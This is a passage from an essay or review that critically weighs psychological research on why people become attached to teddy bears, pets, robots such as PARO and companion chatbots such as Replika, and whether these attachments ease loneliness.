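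In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler starts with the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it is safe, or they would not have paid to stand on it, but many tremble and want to step back. She calls this response an alief. It combines an impression (a long way down), a feeling (fear) and an urge (get off), and it comes from habit or instinct, whatever the person believes.

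A player who hesitates at the incinerator may be in the same state. She believes the cube is a few lines of code, but she has carried it carefully and heard GLaDOS call it her companion, and she still feels reluctant to drop it in the fire. Unlike make-believe, this state does not require her to imagine anything on purpose. It would also explain why Bartneck's participants felt uncomfortable about shocking a robot they did not believe they were hurting.

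Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino (2012) object that aliefs are not a new kind of mental state, only a bundle of familiar ones such as perceptions, emotions and habits. Gendler's account can still hold, because the conflict she describes is real whatever one calls it. A bigger limitation is that alief explains a momentary reaction, such as a flinch, better than a lasting attachment. Someone who spends an afternoon phoning railway stations about a lost teddy bear is making plans, which takes more than a gut reaction.

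### Telling the answers apart

Asking people what they believe will do little to show which of the four accounts is right. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that people may be unable to report accurately how they think about a robot. All four accounts also predict that most people, if asked, would deny that the thing has a mind. The accounts differ more in what they predict people will do.

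Distracting people with a second task is one useful way to test why they are polite to machines. The task should make them more polite if they are polite because they aren't thinking, but less responsive if they are imagining a character, because imagining takes attention. Reeves and Nass themselves similarly argued that anthropomorphism takes effort and tends to disappear when people are tired.

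Reminding people what the object is would help distinguish mindlessness from alief. A mindless habit should weaken once a person notices that she is thanking a computer, whereas an alief should persist, as it does in visitors to the glass walkway who are still afraid while they study the glass. Reminders should make little difference to someone who is playing along, unless they spoil the game, because she knew the facts from the start.

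Researchers could separate alief from make-believe by telling players that a different box is now the companion. Children pretending that stumps are bears can stop at once by agreeing to, but visitors frightened at the Grand Canyon can't end their fear that way. Players who were only pretending should therefore switch easily, while those with a gut feeling for the first box should still hesitate to burn it.

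The depiction account's clearest prediction is that people's answers will depend on how the questions are worded. Researchers could test this by repeating the Robovie study with separate questions about the machine and the character it plays. If Clark and Fischer are right, participants should mostly say that the character has feelings and the machine does not, and fewer should be unable to answer. If participants still insist that the machine itself is half alive, the critics who think robots are a category of their own have the better case.

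Offering people a modest sum of real money to burn the cube would help identify any who sincerely believe it can suffer. Those people should refuse. Someone who was pretending should accept without much trouble, and someone with an alief might accept and feel bad.

*Portal* would be a good place to run some of these tests, because researchers can change one thing at a time. They could remove the hearts for some players and GLaDOS's remarks about friendship for others, while still telling everyone to keep the box. They could give half the players a string of numbers to remember while they decide, and time how long each player stands in front of the incinerator.

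## Do these attachments comfort people?

An attachment to an object, animal or machine could soothe someone in the moment, make them less lonely over the years, or take the place of their friends, and it could have any one of these effects without the others. A woman who hugs her old teddy bear after a row with her boyfriend may feel better within minutes, but be just as lonely a year later and see her friends as often as before. Psychologists have studied immediate comfort mainly in experiments that last less than an hour, and long-term loneliness mainly in surveys of pet owners. They have hardly tested directly whether these attachments replace friends.

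### Comfort after rejection

Researchers can't make people lonely for months, so they make them feel rejected for a few minutes instead. They may ask people to remember being left out, tell them that nobody wants to work with them, or have them play an online game of catch in which the other players stop throwing them the ball. Then they look for something that makes the rejection hurt less.

*Furry Friends* (McConnell, Folmsbee and Aldstadt, 2025) describes an experiment that McConnell and others published in 2011. Pet owners first completed a questionnaire about their self-esteem, sense of belonging, control over their lives and sense of meaning. Some then spent five minutes writing about a time when others had rejected them, while the rest wrote about their morning routine. Next, each person spent five minutes drawing a map of their surroundings or writing about why they liked either their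 best friend or their favourite pet, and then answered the questionnaire again. Among those who had recalled a rejection, scores fell steeply for people who drew a map, but not for those who wrote about a friend or a pet.

The reviewers conclude that thinking about a pet was "just as effective" as thinking about a best friend. The experiment can't establish this, because it divided 97 students into six groups of about 16, and a study with groups that small could easily miss a real difference. The comparison task, drawing a map, was also dull, so writing about anything a person loves might have helped. In the research on social surrogates, thinking about a favourite television programme had a similar effect.

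Two later experiments from the same laboratory suggest that animals comfort people partly because people see minds in them. In 2016, Christina Brown and her colleagues had people recall a rejection and then look at pictures of cats and dogs. The pictures most helped people with a strong general tendency to anthropomorphize. In 2019, McConnell's group asked owners to write about a time when their pet had acted either like a member of the family or like an animal. Those who wrote about their pet acting like family felt better afterwards than the others and described the pet as more sympathetic and considerate. But they had probably recalled something endearing, and having a more pleasant memory in mind could by itself explain why they felt better.

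Tai, Zheng and Narayanan (2011), in *Touching a Teddy Bear Mitigates the Negative Effects of Social Exclusion*, gave 181 students in Singapore a personality test and then a false forecast of their future. The researchers told some that they would end up alone, some that they would always have rewarding relationships, and some that they would be prone to accidents. All the students then evaluated an 80-centimetre teddy bear, supposedly as a consumer product. Half had it on their lap for three minutes, and the others looked at it from an arm's length away. Afterwards, the experimenter asked how many further experiments they would volunteer for, up to three.

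| Forecast | Touched the bear | Only looked at it |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in later life | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| Rewarding relationships | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Prone to accidents | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The bear made a clear difference only to students who expected to be alone. If touching it were merely fun, it should also have cheered up the students who expected accidents. However, the statistical evidence that the bear's effect depended on the forecast was borderline (*p* = 0.05).

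In a second experiment, with 95 students, the rejection was more immediate. Students met in groups of four and said whom they would like to work with. The experimenter then told some that everyone had chosen them and others that nobody had. After evaluating the bear, each student divided $10 with an anonymous stranger. Rejected students gave $4.50 on average if they had touched the bear and $3.33 if they had only looked at it. Accepted students gave slightly less if they had touched it ($4.02 against $4.72), which nobody had predicted. That difference was not significant on its own, but it accounts for more than a third of the gap between the effect of touching the bear on rejected students and its effect on accepted students.

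Tai and colleagues think the bear worked by improving people's mood. They did not ask about mood, in case the question influenced how much students gave. Instead, they counted positive words in the students' explanations of how they had divided the money. Rejected students who had touched the bear used more of them (4.68% of words against 2.83%). But students wrote these explanations after deciding, and someone who has just given money to a stranger has kinder things to write about than someone who has kept it, so the generosity may explain the positive words.

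The experiments by Tai and colleagues also don't show that the object had to be a bear. In Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1950s, baby monkeys taken from their mothers preferred a cloth-covered model to a wire one, even when only the wire one gave milk. A soft blanket might have had the same effect on the students as the bear, and Tai and colleagues suggest testing one.

### The smiling Roomba

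*Products as Pals* (Mourey, Olson and Yoon, 2017) reports four experiments on humanlike products. People who feel left out often try to make up for it, for example by exaggerating how many friends they have on Facebook. In these experiments, they did so less if they had first interacted with a humanlike product. They also expected to need less contact with people close to them, and were less willing to help others. The DePaulia, a student newspaper, describes one version in which some people saw a picture of a Roomba whose front looked like a smile, and others saw the same picture turned 90 degrees, so that only the first group saw a face.

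Other versions used the participant's own phone, according to the World Economic Forum's *In a connected world, people are feeling lonelier*. As in Keefer's phone experiment, participants may just have wanted a way to reach their friends.

The product did less to meet people's social needs when the researchers pointed out that it was not alive. This fits a mindless social habit better than a gut feeling, although the reminder may also have spoiled a game people were enjoying. The participants had no history with the product, so the result may not apply to long attachments. A man who has slept beside the same stuffed bear for thirty years has presumably been told many times that it is not alive.

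Tai and colleagues found that rejected students became more generous after touching a teddy bear, while Mourey and colleagues found that rejected people became less generous after seeing a smiling Roomba. Both teams interpreted the change as a sign of comfort. Tai and colleagues assumed that rejection makes people withdraw, so a comforted person helps more. Mourey and colleagues assumed that it makes people try to win others over, so a comforted person has less need to be generous. Both reactions to rejection are plausible, and which one people show may depend on whether they see a chance of being accepted. But if comfort can either raise or lower generosity, then generosity is a poor measure of comfort. The teams also disagree about mood, since Tai and colleagues attribute their effect to it and Mourey and colleagues do not.

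Both assumptions may also be weaker than they seemed at the time. In *Three Unsuccessful Attempts to Replicate the Effects of Social Exclusion*, Ng, Leung and colleagues (2020) repeated two well-known experiments, one in which rejection made people less helpful and one in which it made them keener to meet others. The original effects were very large, at 2.16 and 1.14 standard deviations. In three studies with 249, 250 and 182 people, Ng and colleagues found effects of between 0.12 and 0.25. They did not test bears or Roombas, and they presented the work as a conference poster. But if rejection barely changes how helpful people are, a bear can do little to restore their helpfulness, and an experiment with about 24 people in each group is far too small to detect such a small effect.

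The experiment on thinking about pets is less vulnerable to this problem, because participants directly reported how they felt before and after. It is reasonable to believe that a loved animal, or the thought of one, somewhat eases the hurt of a rejection for a few minutes. The evidence that objects comfort people comes more from owners' reports and from how children behave with their blankets than from these experiments.

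### Are pet owners less lonely?

During the first COVID-19 lockdown in the UK, researchers surveyed more than 5,000 people who lived with animals. As McConnell and colleagues report, 87% said their animal helped them cope emotionally, and 95% could not imagine being without it. These answers show how attached the owners were, but not whether they were less lonely than they would have been without a pet, which nobody can judge about their own life.

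It is hard to tell whether pets reduce loneliness by comparing owners with other people, because the two groups differ before any pet arrives. Families with children and a garden are more likely to get a dog, which would make owners seem less lonely even if the dog had no effect. Other people, such as widows, may get a cat because they are lonely, which would make owners seem lonelier.

Kretzler, König and Hajek (2022), in *Pet ownership, loneliness, and social isolation*, reviewed 24 observational studies, in which researchers did not decide who got a pet. Among adults before the pandemic, they found no significant association overall between owning a pet and loneliness. Studies from the pandemic mostly found that owners were less lonely, perhaps because a dog matters more when nobody may visit. Results for social isolation, meaning how few people someone sees, were more favourable to pet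 ownership, but only two studies had measured it. The reviewers rated half the studies as good and half as fair. Hardly any studies had recorded more than once whether people owned a pet.

Later evidence has not strengthened the case for pets. In the representative Swiss survey, *Factors of pet ownership associated with human health*, owners and non-owners were almost equally lonely once the researchers had adjusted for age, household size and other differences (estimated gap −0.01, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.09). McConnell and colleagues nonetheless write that owners are less lonely than other people, citing their own studies from 2011 and 2017. They acknowledge "mixed or null findings" only in a single clause near the end of their review.

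A few studies have followed the same people over time. *Does owning a pet protect older people against loneliness?* (Pikhartova, Bowling and Victor, 2014) used a long-running English survey of people aged 50 and over. Participants answered questions about pets in 2001 and 2010, and about loneliness every two years from 2004. People who had owned a pet in 2001 were more likely to be lonely later, with odds 1.25 to 1.31 times those of people without one. The association was stronger among women and remained after the researchers accounted for factors such as health, income and marital status. Loneliness also predicted pet ownership among women, as those who were lonely throughout the study were more likely to have a pet at the end of it.

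So at least some older women seem to get pets because they are lonely, and the pets don't cure their loneliness. This doesn't show that pets make people lonely, because Pikhartova and colleagues did not know who still had a pet in the years between the two questions. Ownership in their sample fell from 41% to 29%, and many of the animals from 2001 must have died by 2010. Some former owners may have been lonely because they missed their pets.

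*Companion Animal Relationships and Adolescent Loneliness during COVID-19* compared how lonely adolescents said they were before and during the pandemic. Loneliness did not differ significantly between pet owners and non-owners before the pandemic, but it then rose more among owners. This conflicts with most studies of adults from the same period, and nobody has a good explanation for the discrepancy.

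Following people who get a pet for the first time should be more informative. In one such study, included in Kretzler and colleagues' review, new dog owners reported less loneliness when asked about the past week, but not on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which covers their relationships more generally. A dog could plausibly make an evening less lonely without changing how someone feels about the friends she lacks. McConnell's group found that people who adopted a cat or dog from a shelter were less depressed two months later, especially if they saw the animal as supportive. But people may well adopt when they are feeling low, and many would have felt better two months later anyway.

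Random assignment would solve most of these problems, and it is possible at least for short visits. *A pilot randomized controlled trial to examine the impact of a therapy dog intervention* randomly assigned patients in a psychiatric ward to sessions with a therapy dog, conversation without a dog, or usual care, and measured loneliness before and after each session. Among patients who had no dog at home, loneliness fell most in the group that saw the dog. It also fell after conversation alone, so part of the relief may have come from the person who brought the dog. Because the dog left after each session, the trial tested momentary comfort, even though its questionnaire measured loneliness.

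In an experiment published in 2001, Karen Allen and her colleagues randomly assigned some stockbrokers with high blood pressure to adopt a pet. Those who adopted had lower blood pressure under stress than those who did not. The experiment did not measure loneliness, and a similar trial for lonely people would need participants willing to let chance decide whether they get a dog.

### A robot seal in dementia care

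Researchers can assign robots at random more easily than pets, because robots don't need years of care. The best-studied is PARO, a Japanese robot in the shape of a baby harp seal. It has white fur, responds to touch and sound, moves its flippers and cries like a real seal pup. Care homes use it mostly with people who have dementia.

The largest trial, which Wendy Moyle and her colleagues published in 2017, included the kind of comparison that the teddy bear experiments lacked. It involved 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some homes gave residents PARO, a robotic seal, for 15 minutes three times a week, some gave them the same seal switched off, and the rest provided usual care. After ten weeks, the researchers judged from video recordings that residents with the working robot showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care. The working robot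 did better than the switched-off seal only at holding residents' attention, as they looked at it and talked to it more. The three groups did not differ on a standard questionnaire about agitation.

The robot seal was still furry and babyish when switched off, so its look and feel may matter more for improving a resident's mood than whether it responds. This fits the evidence that people can take comfort from a blanket.

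The trial measured mood and behaviour, not loneliness. In a smaller trial, published in 2013, Hayley Robinson and her colleagues studied 40 residents of a home in New Zealand. Those who spent time with PARO became less lonely over 12 weeks than those who took part in other activities. In one of the Aibo studies that Ananto and Young review, residents became less lonely with either Aibo or a living dog. Ananto and Young also point out that this research is narrow. Most of it concerns older people in care homes, who may have few visitors and little to do, and so may welcome almost anything new. We can't tell from it how a robot would affect a lonely man of forty who lives alone and has a job.

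People with dementia may also respond differently from Mourey and colleagues' participants, who took less comfort from a product after being reminded that it was not alive. Such reminders don't reduce the comfort of a resident who forgets, or never fully understands, that the PARO seal is a machine. This may make PARO more effective for her, but it also makes the trials a poor guide to how healthy adults would feel about a robot they know is a machine.

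### Hoarding

Seeing a mind in things can also make them hard to part with. People with hoarding disorder find it so distressing to throw possessions away that clutter fills the rooms they live in. In 2013, Kiara Timpano and Ashley Shaw found that young adults who anthropomorphized more also reported more hoarding behaviour, and Nick Neave and his colleagues found a similar association two years later. Anthropomorphism could plausibly lead to hoarding, because a chipped mug is harder to throw away if its owner feels that the mug would mind.

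These are correlations among people who mostly did not have hoarding disorder. Someone who can't throw out a mug may start to talk about its feelings to justify keeping it, and anxiety about losing others may lead a person both to cling to things and to humanize them. Many hoarded objects are old newspapers and carrier bags, which people say they keep because they might be useful. Most people who name their cars have no trouble with clutter.

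Animal hoarders keep more animals than they can look after, and often don't recognize that the animals are hungry or ill. Prato-Previde and colleagues argue that empathy, attachment and anthropomorphism, which usually help people treat animals well, become distorted in these cases. This seems surprising, because someone who sees a mind in a cat should notice that it is suffering.

Part of the answer may lie in the distinction between two kinds of empathy. Empathic concern is directed at another and goes with recognizing what the other feels. Personal distress is directed at oneself, and makes a person worse at recognizing another's feelings and less likely to help. A woman who takes in a stray cat because she can't bear to think of it outside relieves her own distress as soon as the cat is indoors. She may then welcome a thirtieth cat as readily as the first, even though she feeds it much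 less.

Prato-Previde and colleagues also discuss owners who regard animals as part of themselves and cannot imagine living without them. A hoarder who feels this way would resist giving up any of the animals, even for the animals' own good. This does not make anthropomorphism harmful in general. The same review links having no tendency to anthropomorphize with greater acceptance of animal cruelty.

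### Do substitutes keep people from each other?

Loneliness is unpleasant, but it may be useful if it drives people to seek company. A lonely person who phones an old friend risks an awkward conversation or no answer, while her dog is pleased to see her every time. The worry is that the dog, or a teddy bear or a Roomba, eases her loneliness enough that she never calls her friend.

Mourey and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this. People who felt left out said they would spend more time talking to friends and family, unless they had first interacted with a humanlike product. The researchers warn that such products may thwart people's "motivation to engage with real people". In the University of Kansas press release *Products can be pals when you're lonely, but it may cost you* (2017), co-author Olson suggests that people who notice themselves talking more to Siri might ask whether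 they are lonely.

However, the participants only predicted whom they would talk to, and they did so a few minutes after an artificial rejection. The researchers did not check whether anyone made fewer calls that week. Someone who feels reassured may also have less need to call a friend urgently but still see her as planned. In Tai and colleagues' study, by contrast, rejected students became more willing to help after holding the bear, although giving money to an anonymous stranger does little to start a friendship.

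The limited evidence on pets suggests that they don't isolate their owners from other people. Kretzler and colleagues found two studies on the question, and in both, owners were less socially isolated. McConnell and colleagues cite research in which people walking a dog talked to more strangers, and children in wheelchairs had more friendly conversations when a service dog was with them. They also suggest that some chronically lonely people have good social skills but "choke" when they are anxious, and that an animal beside them might calm them enough to use those skills. The Swiss and English surveys give no sign that pets help in this way often enough to reduce loneliness in general.

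Much of the social contact that a pet brings depends on the animal needing to go out. Walking a dog every morning lets its owner meet the same people in the park, though the dog may also stop her from staying overnight with a friend. A cat, a teddy bear or a Roomba doesn't take its owner anywhere. Robots in care homes may bring people together as dogs do, because residents share them. Ananto and Young report that older people talked to each other more after spending time with PARO, a robotic seal. Someone who lives alone with PARO would have nobody at home to talk to about it.

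A proper test would follow lonely people for a year after they got a dog, a robot or neither, and count how often they saw friends and made new ones. No study described here has done that, so the worry that these attachments replace human company remains a reasonable guess, supported by a few minutes of laboratory behaviour. Speaking of the products of 2017, when Siri could set a timer and tell a joke, Olson told the World Economic Forum that the comfort they give is limited for now, but that the limit may no longer apply as they become "more realistic and engaging".

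## Which of these mechanisms carry over to chatbots?

People confided in computers long before companion chatbots existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions. ELIZA searched each sentence for a keyword, such as "mother", and applied a rule that rearranged the user's words into a reply. If a user typed that her mother worried about her, ELIZA might print a question about who else in her family did. When it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on".

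ELIZA played a therapist, which hid how little it could do, because a therapist can ask a patient about boats without knowing anything about them. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) recounts that users treated the program as though it understood them and told it their personal concerns. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Her request alarmed him, but it shows only that she wanted to type something private, as people do in diaries, not that she thought the program understood her.

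Today's chatbots can discuss many subjects, but most still have no face or body, so it isn't obvious how many of the reasons people love cars, dogs and teddy bears also apply to chatbots.

### Fluent language

Robots remind people of humans through their faces and movement, while chatbots do so through fluent language. Until a few years ago, anyone who read a tactful apology could safely assume a person had written it. In a press release quoted by TrendWatching, the psychologist Clara Colombatto says conversation alone can lead people to see a mind in something that looks and works very differently from them.

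Colombatto and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming surveyed people in the United States about ChatGPT for a study published in 2024. Accounts of their result differ. Futurism reported that two-thirds of respondents seemed to believe ChatGPT was conscious, and *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) also says the majority claimed this. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) says more carefully that the majority were willing to attribute "some possibility" of consciousness to such systems, which people can do without believing that ChatGPT is conscious.

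Other questions produce less striking numbers. *AI and Consciousness* also cites a representative survey in which about 20% of US adults said sentient AI already existed, and notes that people generally attribute much less sentience to AI systems than to living things. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), researchers asked members of the public and people who work on AI whether AI models are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness. About half strongly rejected the idea, while some people in both groups accepted it.

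We can't infer a trend from these surveys, because they asked different things. Some people may also use "conscious" to mean only that ChatGPT is clever. To try to prevent this, the survey described in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) defined subjective experience for respondents as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

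Knowing how a machine works should help people correct their first impression that it has a mind, but with chatbots it doesn't always. In 2022 a Google engineer said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and in May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that the chatbot Claude may be conscious, according to ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026). Two cases are weak evidence, but the impression is harder to correct for a chatbot than for an alarm clock on wheels, whose owner only has to remember that a motor moves it. No such simple fact settles whether a chatbot has a mind. Some experts say that today's systems aren't conscious, while others consider the evidence inconclusive.

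Language therefore seems to be a strong humanlike cue. It is less clear whether it leads many people to a firm belief, or whether such a belief has much to do with becoming attached.

### Three weeks with Replika

Loneliness was a poor predictor of who sees minds in gadgets, and wanting company looked more promising. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested both predictors with a chatbot in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They recruited 183 people online and randomly assigned them to one of two daily tasks for 21 days. One group chatted with the companion app Replika about whatever they liked, and the other played word games, such as Wordle and a small crossword. Everyone had to spend at least ten minutes a day on the task and upload screenshots as proof.

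On the first day and at the end of each week, participants completed surveys measuring how lonely they were and how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". In the weekly surveys, they also rated how much they thought Replika or the games had feelings, agency and consciousness and resembled humans in general, and whether the task had helped or harmed their social life.

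Of the 155 people who finished, 78 had used Replika. On average, they did not differ significantly from the players in loneliness, in the effects they reported on their relationships, or in social health, a scale that covers friendships and a sense of belonging. They did want company more than the players did after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and after two, but not after three. If the chatbot had satisfied their desire for company, they should have wanted less of it.

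People who wanted company more on the first day went on to anthropomorphize Replika more (a correlation of 0.40), but wanting company didn't predict how much people anthropomorphized the word games. Loneliness on the first day had almost no correlation with anthropomorphizing Replika (0.03). With 78 users, the study can't rule out a weak correlation of up to about 0.25, but it doesn't support the idea that lonely people are especially likely to see a mind in a chatbot.

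Users who anthropomorphized Replika more also reported that it had a larger effect on their relationships with friends and family (0.52), usually for the better. Guingrich and Graziano then ran a mediation analysis and found that the data fit a chain in which wanting company leads people to humanize the chatbot, and humanizing it increases its social effects. Anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting an effect.

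A mediation analysis can't show that the chain is causal. The researchers randomly chose who used Replika, but not how human each person thought it was. A user who enjoyed the chats may have rated Replika both as more lifelike and as better for her social life, without either opinion causing the other. This is more likely because the anthropomorphism questionnaire had people rate whether the chatbot seemed "apathetic" or "responsive" and "stagnant" or "lively", and most people would rather talk to something responsive and lively.

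The results for word games strengthen this suspicion. People who saw more of a mind in the games also reported that the games had affected their relationships more. The estimate for this link was almost the same as for Replika (0.31 against 0.30), although hardly anyone can have formed a friendship with a word game. Among Replika users, anthropomorphism also had no significant link with social health, which the researchers measured without mentioning the chatbot. A stronger test would change the chatbot itself, as a trial of relationship-seeking chatbots has done.

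Guingrich and Graziano contacted the participants again four weeks after the study. Only 14 of the 65 Replika users who replied had kept using it, while 40 of the 65 players had kept playing the games. Evidently, most people who receive a companion chatbot don't become attached to it within three weeks.

Studies suggest that whether people grow attached to a chatbot depends on the chatbot and on what they talk to it about. Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to Mitsuku, an older chatbot, seven times over three weeks. They liked it less over time and told it less about themselves. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, 89 people talked to one of four newer chatbots, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and grew more attached to it, though not more dependent on it. The newer chatbots were more fluent, but Chandra's team also instructed participants to use them in a social and emotional way,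 for example to talk through struggles in their lives. Mitsuku's users had five minutes at a time to get acquainted.

These studies offer less evidence about effectance, the wish to understand and predict. None of them varied how predictable the chatbot was, whereas Waytz and colleagues did this with gadgets. Unpredictability could plausibly lead people to anthropomorphize chatbots too, because chatbots can give two different answers to the same question and few users could explain why. There is a small hint of this in the word games, where Guingrich and Graziano suggest that players saw a mind in the game because it can seem like an opponent, whose next move a player wants to guess.

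### The four markers of attachment

De Freitas argues that companion chatbots fit attachment theory better than most things people get attached to. He calls them hyper attachment objects because they combine qualities that are usually spread across several kinds of relationship. The table gives his comparison with other targets of attachment. A "yes" means the quality is at least partly typical of the target, and "sentient" means people perceive an inner life, whether or not there is one.

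| Quality | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Empathetic | | | | yes | yes |
| Available | yes | | yes | | yes |
| Sentient | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Validating | | | | yes | yes |
| Non-judgmental | | | yes | | yes |
| Elicits caregiving | | | yes | yes | yes |

Only the chatbots have every quality on the list De Freitas chose, but a different list would give a different winner. A teddy bear would beat a chatbot if the list included touch, and so would a neighbour if it included the ability to drive someone to hospital. Some of the entries are also debatable. Objects get no "yes" for being non-judgmental, even though a blanket can't criticize anyone. And a chatbot is available only as long as its maker keeps it running, as Cheng Yu found when she lost Ai Rui.

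De Freitas's evidence is strongest for the first three markers of attachment. For proximity maintenance, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app daily, some of whom kept it open while they worked. In another study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone or anything else they rated except a close family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they rated. For separation distress, he cites the grief that users report when a companion changes or disappears. For the safe haven, he cites experiments on momentary loneliness and a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, in which 12% had used an AI companion for emotional or mental health support.

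The evidence is weakest for the secure base, which would require a chatbot to give people confidence in the rest of their lives. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university than students who did not get the app. He also mentions that 18% of the teenagers had practised social interactions with a companion, but a person can rehearse a conversation in front of a mirror without drawing security from the mirror. His third piece of evidence is the link that Guingrich and Graziano found between anthropomorphism and reported social effects, which has the problems described above.

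Zilcha-Mano and colleagues ran a more direct test with pets, counting the goals people listed after thinking about their dog or cat. Researchers could do the same with Replika users by asking half to think about their chatbot and half about a human friend, who would be a fairer comparison than an acquaintance.

Who took part also matters. The users who felt closer to Replika than to their friends had chosen the app and stayed with it, while most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants, who had not chosen it, stopped using it. So a companion chatbot may be a powerful attachment figure for some people and a mildly interesting app for others. De Freitas's table describes the chatbot, so it can't explain this difference, which must come partly from the user.

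### Anxious users

Attachment anxiety is an obvious candidate to explain that difference, since it predicted anthropomorphism of gadgets better than loneliness did, and Keefer's experiments linked it to clinging to belongings. *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (Petrova, 2025) describes a survey by Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang of 504 Chinese adults who had used conversational AI. People with more attachment anxiety reported a stronger emotional bond with the AI and more problematic use, such as trying to cut back and failing. The bond accounted for part of the link between anxiety and problematic use.

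Heng and Zhang used statements such as "I think AI is alive" to measure how humanlike people found AI. Attachment anxiety was strongly linked to problematic use among people who scored high on these statements, but had no significant link among those who scored low. Anxious people in both groups formed bonds with the AI, but the bonds were stronger among those who saw it as humanlike.

This is what we would expect if a chatbot serves an anxious person as a relationship. Someone who fears that a friend will stop replying gets little reassurance from a search engine, but may get a lot from something that seems like a person and always replies. However, Heng and Zhang surveyed people only once, so the influence could also run the other way. People who can't control their chatbot use may lose touch with friends and become more anxious about them, and talking to AI all day may lead them to think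 of it as alive. The questions about bonds and problematic use may also overlap, since people who can't cut back are likely to say they are attached.

Chatbots can reassure anxious people, but they may also create anxiety. According to attachment theory, people become anxious about attachment figures who respond inconsistently. Unlike a teddy bear, a companion chatbot can suddenly change personality after an update, and De Freitas suggests that this could have the same effect.

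### Closeness without much of a mind

The evidence so far suggests that users who see more of a mind in a chatbot form stronger bonds with it. Sahandi and Banks challenge this with data on 467 adults in the United States and Britain who used text-based AI for social purposes. Three-quarters named a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, as their companion.

Sahandi and Banks used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. Two of their five measures covered the quality of the companionship. The other three covered practical reasons for using the AI, how far people thought it could feel, and how close they felt to it. To show closeness, people chose one of seven pairs of circles that overlapped by different amounts. The researchers then compared the groups on loneliness and on relatedness, meaning how far using the AI made people feel close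 to others and cared for. All scores below are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Group | Share of users | Closeness to the AI | AI can feel | Relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 1.69 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 3.43 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 3.36 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
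| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 3.94 | 6.00 | 2.63 |

Even the most bonded users rated the AI's ability to feel just below the midpoint of the scale. Sahandi and Banks conclude that people can have deep companionship with an AI without attributing a mind to it. They explain this with self-expansion theory, developed by the psychologist Arthur Aron and others. According to the theory, people want to extend their abilities, resources and perspectives, and one way to do so is to get close to someone and come to treat that person's strengths as partly their own. On this account, usefulness and affection go together, as they did in the survey, where the most bonded users also had the strongest practical reasons for using the AI (6.95, against 4.56 in the least bonded group).

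This mechanism is close to William James's idea that possessions become part of the self. Unlike the others, it explains why a person may grow fond of the chatbot that helped her through a statistics course because she became more capable with it, much as a soldier called his robot an extension of his hands.

The conclusion about minds goes too far, though. The most bonded users, a group of only about 30 people, gave the highest ratings for feeling. Their average of 3.94 could mean that they were all undecided or that they were about evenly split on whether the AI could feel. The survey also left out agency, which people see in machines more readily than they see feeling. A user might be sure that ChatGPT understands her and still deny that it can feel pleasure or fear.

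A better argument for their view comes from the two middle groups. Neutral and casual users rated the AI's capacity to feel almost the same (3.43 and 3.36), but the casual users felt much closer to it and got more relatedness from it. Something other than a perceived capacity to feel must therefore distinguish the groups, but we can't identify it from the survey because participants answered only once.

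Group membership also accounted for 34% of the variation in relatedness, the feeling of being cared for, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Like a pet, a chatbot can apparently give someone a sense of closeness without making them less lonely.

### Giving a soft toy a voice

A chatbot can talk, but a new user has no history with it, as they might with a soft toy they have owned for thirty years. Deco, a phone app that Jiang and colleagues built, combines conversation with that kind of history. The owner photographs a cherished object and tells the app its story, and Deco turns it into a small animated character that chats, keeps a diary and sends messages. Through the phone's camera, the owner can see the character's speech bubbles beside the real object.

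Before their week-long trial, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the object made a difference. Twenty-five people each used Deco and a digital-only companion that ran on the same language model and also had a name, a personality and a backstory. They rated their emotional bond with Deco's character at 5.80 out of 7 and with the digital-only companion at 3.36. All but one preferred Deco. The twelve who had given the digital-only companion real memories of their object as its backstory also felt a stronger bond with Deco.

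People more often asked Deco's character what it had been doing, and more often asked the digital-only companion who it was. One participant described Deco as "something you raise" and the other companion as "something you use". This supports the idea that shared history can carry over to a chatbot, as long as people accept it as the same companion. But Deco also had the camera feature and ready-made diary entries, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the object. Participants were also unlikely to be neutral, because they had just watched their favourite toy come to life.

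The one person who preferred the digital-only companion had brought a blanket. They loved it but had never imagined a personality for it, and could write only three sentences of backstory. The blanket therefore offered little of the character that a chatbot could take from a teddy bear. This is only one case, but it fits the distinction between comfort from an object and companionship from an object imagined as someone.

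Although language makes an unfamiliar thing seem more like someone, the wrong language can also make a familiar object feel strange. In the interviews that preceded the app, seven of the nine owners disliked the idea of their object speaking articulately, and some called it "eerie". The owner of the toy seal preferred it to be endearingly ignorant, so Deco's seal tilts its head when someone shows it an equation.

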